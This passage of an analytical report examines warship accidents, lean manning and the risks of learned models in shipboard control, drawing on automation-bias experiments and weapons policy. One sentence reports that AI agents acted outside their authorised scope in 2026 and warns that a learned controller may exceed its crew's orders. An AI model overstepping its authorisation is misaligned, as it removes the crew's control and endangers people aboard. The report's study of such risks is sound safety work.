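The grounding pushed the stern down, so more of the gash was under water. To pump the ship out, the crew had to open and close the right valves and supply high-pressure seawater, which drives a jet that creates suction. They normally worked these valves from the IPMS. The collision had broken the seawater pipe and left the control room unable to operate several valves, and some of the local backup panels were also damaged.

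The last resort was to turn the valves by hand, but many were under floor plates that the Navy had bolted down to protect against shock. In the aft generator room, the water rose so fast that the engine assistant could not reach one of the valves.

The crew removed none of the floodwater, and only 6.4 cubic metres of water from a ballast tank. Navantia estimates that the ship's own pumps meanwhile drove 110 tonnes of seawater into the hull through the broken pipe, about 17 times as much as the crew removed. Navantia designed the system, so it has an interest in how it is judged, and the Norwegian investigators did not check the figure. They found that several valves leaked when closed, which spoiled the suction, and that the crew had almost no way to tell. A test on a sister ship showed that the control system had no instrument to confirm that water was leaving the ship.

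Better pumping would only have delayed the sinking, because the flooding would eventually have overwhelmed the system. Closing doors and hatches might have prevented the sinking. The Navy's handbook required the crew to shut all of them after a general alarm, but the frigates normally left some doors open so that people could carry equipment through. Hoses and cables for the portable pumps also ran through doorways. The crew left many openings unsealed when they abandoned ship. According to the investigators' summary of the report, these openings would have sunk the ship even without the grounding.

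The Navy already had a warning from a 2016 exercise aboard Helge Ingstad, in which inspectors noted that the crew had left large parts of the ship open when they abandoned it.

### The missing stability tool

To decide whether to stay aboard, the crew needed to know whether the ship would stay afloat. The IPMS included a stability calculator meant to work this out from sensors in the tanks and flooded compartments. In 2017, three of the ship's crew tested the calculator for a course assignment and found so many software errors that they recommended using it only for training. They raised the problem again shortly before the accident, and nobody aboard used the calculator that night.

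The marine engineer officer turned to a printed chart, which showed the expected outcome for any unbroken row of flooded compartments but did not cover cases where dry compartments lay between flooded ones. He feared that the six compartments nearest the stern had flooded completely, and the chart's entry for that case was "vessel lost". The captain ordered everyone to abandon ship at 04:51, when the ship was leaning about four degrees. The investigators considered the decision understandable given what the crew knew.

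The crew had tested the calculator and rightly stopped using it, but they had no good substitute.

### Skill and lean manning

The investigators' organisational findings concern training, manning, maintenance and supervision, and do not include over-trust in automation. Navigators had received very few courses on their own ship's rudder and propulsion systems. The crew seldom practised responding to the loss of several means of communication at once, because the Navy considered such a loss unlikely. A busy sailing programme often left no time to stop in open water and practise responding to a loss of engines and steering.

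Over-trust played a part mainly in the planning. Whoever decided that the telephones would not all fail together relied on redundancy more than the ship's layout justified. The bridge watch trusted the rudders too little and gave up on equipment that worked.

The Norwegian Navy's 2004 lean manning concept set the frigates' crews at roughly half the NATO standard to save money. It relied on extensive automation, especially for damage control, and on every officer being able to do a subordinate's job and understand a superior's. According to the manning plan, the crew had no redundancy and the combat system was "extremely sensitive to vacancies".

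By November 2018 the Navy was not meeting these conditions. The crew had earned a grade of "very satisfactory" in an inspection early that year, but 51 of them had since been replaced. The regular marine engineer officer was on leave, so the first engineer was filling in for him, and a former second engineer had become first engineer. They may both have been capable, but neither had been in his post for more than a few months.

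In the first ten minutes, the crew lacked a working link between rooms and a shared knowledge of the backups. A shortage of people does not explain those minutes very well. The crew filled the main posts in the machinery control room within 75 seconds, partly because the watch had just changed and the previous team was still there. Three qualified officers of the watch were on the bridge by about 04:07. A larger crew with the same training might have done no better in that time, though it could have kept more experience aboard when people went on leave.

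### Thor Heyerdahl

Lean manning contributed to another failure four years later, on a frigate of the same class. On 6 August 2022, Thor Heyerdahl was arriving at its base in Bergen for maintenance when a mooring rope got into its bow thruster. This set off a series of events in which the ship temporarily lost power and propulsion.

The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on incident with HNoMS Thor Heyerdahl with loss of power supply* (2023) found that several technical faults the Navy already knew about directly affected the incident. Key personnel were also absent, and neither the crew nor the Navy had a good idea of how their absence would affect the response to an emergency. The captain had to decide whether the ship was safe to sail, but had no practical way to find out what several apparently minor defects would do together.

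A calculation shows why defects and absences are worse together. Suppose restoring power requires a standby generator, a switch, a fuel pump, a telephone and an engineer who knows the procedure, and each is available 95% of the time. If their availabilities are independent, all five will be available together only about 77% of the time.

| Condition of the ship | Chance that all five are available |
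|---|---|
| No known defect, no vacancy | 77% |
| A defect makes the generator only 50% reliable | 41% |
| The same defect, and the engineer is aboard only half the time | 21% |

The calculation assumes that the five are independent and have no substitutes. But an experienced engineer might know how to manage without the generator, so losing both the engineer and the generator could be worse than the table shows. A captain who reviews the generator on one list and the crew on another could find each risk acceptable without ever seeing the 21% figure.

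The investigators pointed out several similarities with Helge Ingstad. They also found that the Navy had not done enough about their earlier recommendations on manning, so they addressed a new one to the Ministry of Defence.

### Iver Huitfeldt

During a drone attack in the Red Sea in March 2024, an error affecting the missile launcher left the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt unable to fire missiles for about 30 minutes, according to the Danish government's report on the incident. The report also describes another error, which the crew triggered inadvertently.

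A second fault makes a weapon much harder to repair, because fixing only one may not change the symptom. If two faults each stop a missile from firing and the crew clears one, the missile still will not fire. The crew may then conclude that they fixed the wrong thing and undo the repair.

Iver Huitfeldt still had its gun, and it shot down four drones in all. But Danish press reports said that many of the gun's shells had exploded too early, so the backup was degraded too. A gun also has a much shorter range than a missile. A drone flying at 100 knots covers 50 nautical miles in half an hour, so the crew could not have waited for the missiles to work again if one was already in sight.

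A crew can rarely practise this kind of recovery with live weapons, and only a few people aboard will understand the launcher's software. A small warship may have just one such person, who would have to diagnose the fault while the rest of the watch fought with whatever still worked.

### Eight people on watch

Suppose a ship with a crew of 24 suffers damage like Helge Ingstad's. The crew stands three watches, so eight people are on duty and 16 are asleep or resting. Helge Ingstad's crew filled at least 15 separate jobs, not counting the teams that searched the ship, rescued people and dealt with flooding, or the people who ran to the anchor. The table shows one way for eight people to cover those 15 jobs.

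| Station | Jobs filled aboard Helge Ingstad | People from the watch of eight | Empty until others wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Officer of the watch, helmsman, navigator, outside radio, headcount | 3, one of them both navigating and using the radio | Headcount |
| Combat information centre | Captain, command adviser, operations officer | 0 | All three |
| Machinery control room | Leader, and operators for propulsion, electrical power, pumps and valves, and damage control | 2, one leading and handling propulsion and power, the other handling pumps, valves and damage control | No separate leader, and two consoles without their own operator |
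| Steering gear room | One assistant | 1 | None |
| Aft generator room | One engine assistant | 1 | None |
| Search, rescue, portable pumps and shoring | Several teams | 1, searching alone | Nearly everything |
| Anchor | Several people | 0 | Everyone |

This arrangement assumes that four of the eight know the machinery, which is optimistic. It also leaves nobody free to carry messages, so if the telephones fail, either the person searching for damage or the navigator on the bridge has to do it.

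The officer of the watch could leave the steering gear room empty and send two people to look for damage, which would make sense if the rudders worked. But the officer would have to choose before knowing which part of the ship had failed, and Helge Ingstad's crew were wrong about whether their rudders worked.

If all 16 of the others wake and reach their stations, the ship can put one person in each of the 15 jobs and have nine left for the anchor, search, rescue, pumps and shoring. Helge Ingstad had 122 left for that work. If the damage traps four people in their cabins and four others have to free them, the ship has only one left instead of nine. The collision trapped people in their cabins on Helge Ingstad, and the captain took nearly four minutes to reach the bridge.

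A smaller ship needs fewer people for some of this work, since it has fewer compartments to search and shorter distances to run. Combining jobs would also matter less if the machinery were simpler. The Littoral Mission Vessel's shared command centre also helps, because an officer there could ask the engineer directly to stop the engine, which Helge Ingstad's officer of the watch tried and failed to do for several minutes. But someone would still have to reach the steering gear with a working telephone, and damage to the command centre could disable the steering, engine and combat consoles at once.

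## What changes when a learned model runs the system

Helge Ingstad's helmsman had a procedure that listed which valves to open, because engineers had designed every part of the steering gear and knew how it could fail. Nobody can write such an exact procedure for a learned model, whose behaviour comes from its training data. None of the accidents described so far involved a learned model. The reasons to expect new kinds of failure come from how these models work and from experiments in which people, usually students at a screen, supervised an automated adviser.

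### From a pump's vibration to a warning

Suppose a small warship has a model that monitors the pump supplying oil to a diesel generator. A fixed rule would sound an alarm when oil pressure fell below a set value. The model takes more steps:

1. Sensors measure the pump's vibration, temperature and pressure, and the load on the engine.
2. Software cuts the readings into short stretches and scales them to match the training data.
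3. The model combines these numbers using thousands of weights set during training. It gives a score to each condition it was trained to tell apart, here "healthy", "worn bearing" and "blocked filter".
4. A formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100.
5. If the percentage for a fault passes a cut-off chosen by the designers, a warning appears on the engineer's console, perhaps with a recommendation.
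6. The engineer inspects the pump, or the control system switches to the standby pump by itself.

A common formula for step 4 gives condition *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, a share of

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If the model gives "healthy" a score of 5 and the pump's other two possible conditions scores of 2 and 1, the formula converts these to "94% healthy". That figure only compares "healthy" with the other two conditions. If the pump's mounting cracks, and the training data contained no cracked mountings, the formula still divides 100% among the same three conditions, so the engineer may again see "94% healthy". Designers can add a test for readings unlike the training data, but it also needs a cut-off, and it will miss some strange readings and flag some ordinary ones.

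A model that classifies contacts works much the same way, but chooses among types of aircraft instead of pump conditions. If an ally flies a new drone that resembles a hostile type, the model may label it hostile with high confidence. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical case of the same error on land, in which a model labels a Soviet-designed tank hostile with 89% confidence although a coalition partner is driving it. The example follows from the arithmetic above.

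### How its failures differ from a rule's

Written rules also fail in unexpected conditions. A descending Tornado jet met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but investigators could later read those criteria and explain why the aircraft met them, and engineers could tighten them. Finding out why a learned model gave a wrong answer usually takes a series of tests, and the usual fix, more training, can change its other answers.

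A routine voyage can expose the model to unfamiliar conditions. If engineers trained the pump model on data from a winter in the Baltic and the ship then sails to the Gulf, warmer seawater and thinner oil will shift most of the readings even though nothing is broken. The model might raise false warnings for weeks or mistake a worn bearing for the effect of heat. A fixed pressure alarm might also go off more often, but an engineer could look up its limit and compare it with the reading.

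A model's stated confidence can also be wrong without any malfunction. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Calibration depends on the mix of cases. Suppose designers trained a contact classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts, and it is well calibrated on that mix. On a patrol where one contact in 100 is hostile, a label of "92% hostile" is right only about 10% of the time. The label's odds of 92 to 8 are based on even starting odds, but the starting odds on this patrol are 1 to 99. Dividing the label's odds by 99 gives about 0.12 to 1. The screen doesn't show this error, though an officer who knows the waters may sense that 92% is too high.

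Updates to a learned model are also harder to track. Engineers can list what changed when they edit a written rule, but retraining a model can shift all of its weights. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 1,000 test faults and the new one misses 40. The new version is better overall, but 25 of those 40 could be faults that the old one caught. An engineer who had learned where the old version was weak would now be checking the wrong places. Parasuraman's experiments in the 1990s suggested that people form a fixed view of a device early on. That would make the problem worse, though the experiments did not involve updates. If a model kept learning at sea, the crew would not even have a software release as a sign that it had changed.

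AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, so a learned controller may fail by doing more than its crew told it to.

### A fluent explanation of a wrong answer

Unlike a low-pressure alarm, which indicates only that the pressure is low, a language model can attach a paragraph of reasons to any output. That paragraph may read just as well when the output is wrong.

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people checking alerts about cyberattacks on drones (*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, 2026). All 57 participants had some experience with AI. They judged the same 20 alerts, of which a learned model was right about 14 and wrong about six. The researchers chose alerts for which the model's confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right. One group saw only the model's verdict. A second had a dashboard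 showing which readings had influenced the verdict, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same analysis.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct judgement when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Corrected a wrong judgement when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

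Both kinds of explanation improved decisions overall. But anyone who accepted every verdict from the model would have scored 70%, so the chat group's checking added almost nothing. People in that group who started with the right answer nearly always abandoned it when the model gave a different one. The chat group rated the chat slightly more useful (4.10) than the other group rated the dashboard (3.90).

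Each group had only about 19 people, and they reviewed alerts after the event, not on watch. Nguyen and colleagues tested the three groups together, so the difference between dashboard and chat is less certain than the effect of the explanations. If the result holds on a ship, an engineer who suspects a bearing because the pump feels hot might drop the suspicion after reading a well-written paragraph attributing the heat to warm seawater.

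### Checks that fail together

A second system can catch a model's errors only if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose one model processes the camera and radar data for the contact display, the collision alarm and a written summary for the officer of the watch. If the model misses a small boat, the display doesn't show it, the alarm doesn't sound and the summary doesn't mention it. Their agreement gives the officer no extra evidence that the water is clear, because all three depend on the same model. A shared data feed causes the same problem, as it did on Royal Majesty, even if the models differ.

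The cost of sharing is easy to underestimate. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of faults both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses has a common cause, such as a blocked sensor that supplies both. That makes 1% of faults invisible to both checks, and each still misses another 4% for its own reasons. Together they miss about 0.01 + 0.04², or 1.2%. For a miss rate *m* and a shared fraction *s*, the figure is roughly

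*sm* + ((1 − *s*)*m*)².

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both checks miss | Missed faults in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 25 |
| One fifth | 1.2% | 116 |
| Half | 2.6% | 256 |
| All | 5% | 500 |

Adding a third check of the same kind hardly helps if all three share the common cause in the second row, because missed faults fall only from 116 to 101. A third independent check would cut the 25 missed faults in the top row to about one. An engineer who walks past the machinery and misses 20% of faults, for entirely unrelated reasons, would leave 100 missed faults, slightly fewer than the second model would. The percentages are invented, but they show why a mediocre independent check can be more useful than a good one that shares a sensor. Morgan writes that engineers used to notice trouble from a pump's vibration, a change in the exhaust note or the smell of hot insulation.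 These are useful checks partly because they do not pass through the ship's network.

Even without learned models, one fault can affect a whole fleet. Patriot's overly broad missile criteria were not peculiar to one battery, and Gettysburg's IFF problem affected ships across the US fleet. An article in Small Wars Journal is right that an AI failure would recur in every node running the same model, but it draws too sharp a contrast with the 2003 Patriot failure, which it attributes to one battery's identification system. Learned models make shared faults harder to find, because nobody can look up the faulty rule.

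### Is the operator an independent check?

A person with a window, a camera and some experience should fail for different reasons than a model does. The experiments suggest that seeing the model's advice makes the person's failures less independent of the model's.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether patterns contained more dark or light cells, some with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was wrong, people who saw it erred 32% to 35% of the time, while people who judged the same patterns without it erred 4% of the time. On the mirror-image patterns, where the advice was right, it reduced errors from 13% to between 3% and 5%. People could have caught nearly all the AI's errors, but often didn't once they had seen its answer.

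Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found a similar drawback in a task closer to naval work. They had 142 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. When given recommendations, the students chose faster and more accurately, but they became worse at telling whether the other information on the display was accurate. A navy would not detect this decline if it measured only the quality of routine choices.

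### Cadets and the public

The largest earlier study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). Nine thousand adults in nine countries looked at aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly. They then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. With other factors held constant, people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

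Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. That is plausible, but the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was correct, so a low switching rate could reflect stubbornness rather than good judgment about when to switch.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguished between people changing their answers to follow correct AI recommendations and changing them to follow wrong ones. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task as 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were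 counted, the estimates were 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

The cadets were clearly less prone to this error, but the reason is uncertain. The researchers tentatively credit military education and experience with AI, but the cadets had also volunteered and answered three years after the public did. The study did not test whether people fail to act when the system gives no warning, which may matter more on a watch where the automation alerts the crew only when something is wrong.

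The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of trials against 4.6%). This is generally sensible, but it could not help them here because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report strong under-reliance. Cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. About half of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that they refused nearly nine correct recommendations in ten. The study counted advice as followed only when somebody switched to it, so many of the 229 were probably trials in which the cadet already had the right answer.

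### Under-reliance at the helm

A study with a simulated ship provides better evidence of under-reliance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students turn the ship left or right to avoid collisions, with advice from an automated system. The system used a fixed scoring rule, not a learned model, so the results concern how people treat imperfect advice, not how AI fails. Each student faced 32 situations that required a turn, and the advice was wrong in four of them.

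The students followed correct advice to turn 72% of the time and wrong advice 68% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. They followed advice to turn right, which agreed with the collision rules they had learned, more often than advice to turn left (82% against 61% when the advice was correct). Rejecting correct advice roughly halved the distance at which the ships passed. These rates imply that the students chose the better direction in at most 67% of the 32 situations, while always following the advice would have given the better direction in 87.5%.

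The researchers gave another 56 students a less reliable adviser and showed half of them its confidence in each recommendation. Seeing the confidence figures made no significant difference to how often students complied or how safely they steered. The figures may have varied too little to be useful. On the hardest encounters, students saw a confidence of 65% to 69% and the advice was right 59% of the time. On the easiest, they saw 75% to 80%, which taken literally would have cast doubt on advice that was always right. A display with a wider and more accurate range might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one.

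Under-reliance also depends on what has just happened. In the experiments on general tasks in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people rejected good advice most when their trust was low at the start of an interaction. The correlation between trust and accepting advice was between 0.80 and 0.95, far above the 0.45 that Pharmer and colleagues found in their first experiment. Much of the gap may be due to method, because the higher figures were calculated from averages for groups of interactions at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individuals. The 0.45 is a correlation across individuals, and it means that trust accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in their compliance.

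Attitude surveys are a poor guide to behaviour on watch. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) reports that maritime professionals were generally positive about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions, but worried about its reliability, overreliance on it and loss of expertise. These worries are reasonable, but people who hold them may still follow wrong advice.

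In the ship experiment, the students at the helm hurt their results most by rejecting good advice, while in the drone experiment, the people asking a chat system questions hurt theirs most by giving up good judgements. Telling a crew to trust AI more, or less, would therefore reduce one error but increase the other. The crew needs evidence that helps it tell right advice from wrong, and time to look at it.

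Time may be the scarcer of the two. In these experiments, people knew a decision was coming and had the problem in front of them. Frizell and Weir point out that a warship operator who has to step in suddenly may be doing the job as a secondary duty, and may first have to work out where help is needed. On a watch of 11, that person could be in the middle of another repair.

### The case for earlier detection

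Learned models could still make a small ship safer. A fixed alarm sounds only when one reading crosses a limit, whereas a model can combine small changes in several readings that are each within limits. Morgan warns that existing alarms can miss slow or unusual faults until it is too late. He says this partly to defend traditional watchkeeping, but it is also a good argument for software that looks for patterns. He calls predictive maintenance with AI a major step forward in efficiency, but gives no measurements of how much earlier it finds faults than an engineer does.

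Viking Sky recorded its first low-oil alarm about 37 hours before the blackout. A model that compared oil levels over months could in principle have flagged the decline even earlier.

A learned model might also have failed, because the sensors were unreliable and the crew had logged low oil levels as normal. If trained on those logs, it could have learned that low oil was healthy. Somebody would have had to give it the engine maker's recommended level as a fixed rule.

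A learned model could also reduce false alarms. If it caught as many faults as the hypothetical alarm discussed earlier, with a tenth of the false alarms, about 49% of its warnings would be real instead of 9%. A lone duty engineer would then investigate about two warnings, on average, to find one fault, instead of eleven.

Pharmer and colleagues measured the benefit of good steering advice, not of early fault detection. To show that a model finds engine faults sooner, a navy would have to run it alongside a crew and record when each first detected the same fault, and how many false warnings the model gave. The trial would need to include waters and loads missing from the training data, because the model is least likely to detect faults before the crew in those conditions. Even a few hours' extra warning would help a crew of 23 a lot, because they could wake a second engineer, start a standby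 generator or stay clear of the coast.

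## Training, displays, authority and crew size as remedies

A few hours' warning of a failing pump helps only if someone aboard believes it and knows how to run the standby pump. Navies can train crews on failures, change displays, restrict automatic fire, improve handovers or enlarge crews. Researchers have tested the training fairly directly, but the evidence for the other remedies comes mostly from accidents.

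### Training on failures

Letting operators see a system fail changes their behaviour more than telling them that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, one group experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the other was only told that such failures might occur. The first group later relied less on the alarm and missed fewer faults, but it checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and was just as likely to follow wrong ones.

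Training on silent alarms therefore seems to teach people little beyond silent alarms, although an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a modest effect. In a 2008 experiment on a similar task, trainees who experienced rare failures of a decision aid then checked more of the readings behind its advice, but still not all of them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes more pessimistically that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias in experts or novices. The review and the experiments can both be right about complacency, because practice with a system that works is different from practice with one that fails. They agree that wrong advice remains a problem. The review also found automation bias in teams, so asking a second sailor to confirm a label may add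 less protection than it seems to.

None of these experiments tested people months after their training. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Failures had stronger effects than periods in which the aid worked. This is encouraging because a ship's automation works nearly all the time, but it does not show how often a navy should repeat a drill.

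Unannounced faults at sea could keep the experience fresh and would also make alarms more worth answering. The hypothetical oil alarm discussed earlier sounds about 110 times in 10,000 hours, and about 9% of those alarms are real. If a trainer injects one realistic fault a month, the alarm sounds about 14 more times over that period, and the share caused by a real or injected fault rises to 19%. This works only if the crew can't tell injected faults from real ones, but a crew that expects drills may then treat a real fault as another exercise. The trainer needs a code word for "this is real" and a quick way to restore the system.

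Practising manual control takes few hours. Suppose six people each practise four jobs every three months, such as running an engine from its local panel or turning a valve by hand. If each job takes half an hour and a second person supervises, the total is 24 person-hours, or one hour for each member of a crew of 24. It is harder to find open water and a time when neither person is due to sleep.

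### Displays and controls

A display can prevent mode confusion by showing which station has control, which mode is on and when either last changed. It should also show the ordered and measured values side by side. Labelling the source of each reading would help because an officer who sees "GPS" beside both the chart position and the speed would know that they are not independent checks.

After the USS John S. McCain collision, the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) made seven recommendations to the US Navy. One was to steer destroyers with the McCain's bridge system in computer-assisted modes and use backup manual mode only in an emergency. The report also recommended written procedures for transferring control of steering and thrust between stations, and requiring helmsmen to demonstrate that they could make these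 transfers.

The rule about modes depends on a usable display. A 2018 opinion article from the U.S. Naval Institute quotes the Navy's review of the collision, which found the steering display so dense with information that the crew routinely switched to the other mode. If the Navy orders crews to use the safer mode without changing the display, they will still have a reason to switch.

The Navy also decided to replace the touch-screen throttles. Sailors had overwhelmingly said they preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), which reported that the change would begin within 18 to 24 months. Task & Purpose reported that installation would start in summer 2020 with USS Ramage. It is unclear how many destroyers had the new throttles by 2026.

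A sailor can see and feel when one of two physical levers is further forward than the other, without reading a number. On McCain, this might have exposed the mismatch between the propellers sooner. But a survey of preferences does not measure how quickly people notice an error. Levers can also mislead when control moves to another station, because the lever at the first station stays where it was unless a motor moves it to match.

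Levers and separate gauges take up space and need maintenance, but they require no extra crew, which makes them one of the less demanding remedies for a small ship. However, they add parts that can fail. Even a well-designed lever would not have overcome the reported wiring fault on HMS Chiddingfold.

### Who may switch on automatic fire

The main American policy on automatic weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets.

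US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the systems target equipment such as missiles and not people. A warship's automatic missile defence will usually qualify.

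An exempt system still has to satisfy several other requirements:

- It must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself.
- It must report its own status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The military service must certify that its operators have had suitable training.
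- If the system cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, it must end the engagement or ask for more input.

The second requirement addresses the kind of mode confusion that led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003. The directive also requires testing after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. This testing would catch some of the errors that retraining a learned model can introduce. But the directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a learned model that runs a warship's generators or steering.

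The directive does not specify who aboard a ship may enable automatic fire, or when that person must turn it off, so the ship's standing orders have to. The phrase "appropriate levels" does not settle these questions either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no formal definition, and that US diplomats defended this in 2016 by saying that the right level depends on the circumstances.

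A reasonable order would let only the captain, or one officer named for that watch, enable automatic fire. That person would announce that it was on, every console would show this, and it would turn off after a set time unless renewed. It would also turn off whenever IFF or the data link degraded, friendly aircraft approached or a new watch took over, and would stay off until the responsible officer had reconsidered it.

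A rough calculation shows why the state of the IFF matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that a contact meeting the firing criteria is a hostile missile. Let *g* be the extra chance of stopping a missile that automatic fire gives, *S* the deaths if one gets through, *e* the chance that a human check would have spared a friendly aircraft, and *F* the number of people in that aircraft. If every shot at a friendly aircraft hits, automatic fire saves lives on average when

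*pgS* > (1 − *p*)*eF*.

Suppose automatic fire stops 95% of missiles and manual fire stops 70%. Suppose also that a missile that gets through kills eight people, a friendly jet carries two, and an officer with a radio would spare four in five friendly jets. Automatic fire then leads to fewer expected deaths than manual fire if *p*, the probability that the contact is hostile, is above 44%. In the earlier example of an unanswered IFF query, *p* was 85% when IFF worked and 18% when it was faulty. The same crew facing the same threat should therefore enable automatic fire when IFF works but not when it is faulty.

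The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the loss of the ship. In a large attack, manual fire might stop far fewer than 70% of missiles, which would lower the threshold. A strict rule can therefore leave a ship defenceless, much as the Air Force's ban on firing without permission removed Patriot from the 2003 war. The captain of a small crew also can't stay awake all day, so the named officer needs real authority. A rule about automatic mode would not have stopped Gettysburg from shooting down the jet, because the captain ordered the launch himself.

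The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. No new version seems to have become public by early October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Michael Horowitz, who used to oversee this area at the Pentagon, and Vinh Nguyen argued in June that an update made sense given the pace of technical change, but that its value would depend on its contents, which were still unknown (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

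A revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. If the doctrine becomes practice on small ships, more of their officers will have to monitor automated systems, a job people do poorly.

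### A list of what is broken

Gettysburg's new watch did not know that the ship's IFF was failing, although people who had just left the room did. The obvious remedy is a written list of faults, handed over at every change of watch. An entry such as "IFF intermittent" is too short, because it leaves a tired officer to work out at 23:25 what the fault means for a decision to fire. Each entry should also state which conclusion is no longer safe to draw because of the fault.

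| Degraded system | What the watch will see | Conclusion to avoid | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF, losing some friendly replies | Aircraft without a friendly label | "No reply, so probably hostile" | Ask the carrier which aircraft are still flying |
| Data link, down twice in the last hour | Friendly positions missing or old | "All friendly aircraft are on the screen" | Check the time of the last update, then call by radio |
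| Oil-level sensor on generator 2, reading low | An alarm that keeps clearing itself | "That alarm is always false" | Measure the tank by hand against the written minimum |
| Port steering pump, out of service | Normal steering | "We can afford to lose another pump" | Keep someone near the steering gear in narrow waters |

The officer taking over should repeat the third column aloud, because a signature shows only that the list changed hands. Reading four entries takes a couple of minutes, which a crew of any size can spare.

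The list will stop working if it grows to forty entries or if old faults stay on it until nobody reads them. Giving each entry an expiry date can prevent this. By that date, someone either repairs the fault or asks the captain whether the ship should still sail with it.

### How many people, and with which defects

A crew that can cover every routine watch may still be too small to handle a serious failure. To set a minimum, a navy could choose the worst credible failure for a particular voyage, list the jobs it would create and give each job a time limit. It would then count only the people who could reach each job in time and knew how to do it.

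On a ship with a crew of 24 in three watches, the eight people on watch must handle any job that has to start within three minutes. Restoring power may take 40 minutes, which gives the other 16 time to help. If every watch needs two people who can steer from the steering gear room, one of them as cover in case the other is injured, the ship needs six. It may already have enough sailors and lack only the training, so the minimum crew requirement should specify skills as well as a headcount.

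Someone also needs the power to enforce crewing minimums. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that Thor Heyerdahl's crew did not meet key requirements of the Navy's crewing concept, yet the frigate sailed. The investigators asked for a more robust concept and for comprehensive, independent supervision of naval activity. They had recommended such supervision before, and repeated the recommendation because the Ministry of Defence had not responded.

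The same supervisor could enforce limits on combined defects, which Thor Heyerdahl's captain had no practical way to assess. A table could list each vital function, such as steering or electrical power, with every working way to provide it and the people aboard who can operate each one. A generator would count as a backup only if someone aboard could start it by hand. If any function had fewer than two independent ways to provide it, counting people as well as equipment, the ship would stay in port or sail only with restrictions.

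This rule gives a captain under pressure to sail a reason not to report a defect. Navies would therefore need to inspect the equipment themselves from time to time and avoid punishing crews whose honest reports keep a ship in port.

### Recruits, money and help from shore

Fatigue is another argument for larger crews. The U.S. Naval Institute article cites studies in which people standing a rotating three-section watch reacted about as slowly as drivers at or over the legal alcohol limit. It recommends four watch sections instead of three. On a ship with a crew of 24, that would reduce each watch from eight people to six, and keeping eight would take a crew of 32, a third more.

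People account for up to 40% of a ship's lifetime cost, according to the same article. If crew costs rose in proportion, a third more people would add up to about 13% to the total. Finding the extra sailors may be harder than paying them. Unfilled posts at sea in the US Navy rose from about 1,500 in 2016 to more than 6,500 in 2017, and Japan's pool of recruits is shrinking. Raising the minimum crew from 24 to 32 would reduce the number of ships that a navy with 240 qualified sailors can crew from ten to seven. If it needs ten ships on patrol, some waters would go unwatched.

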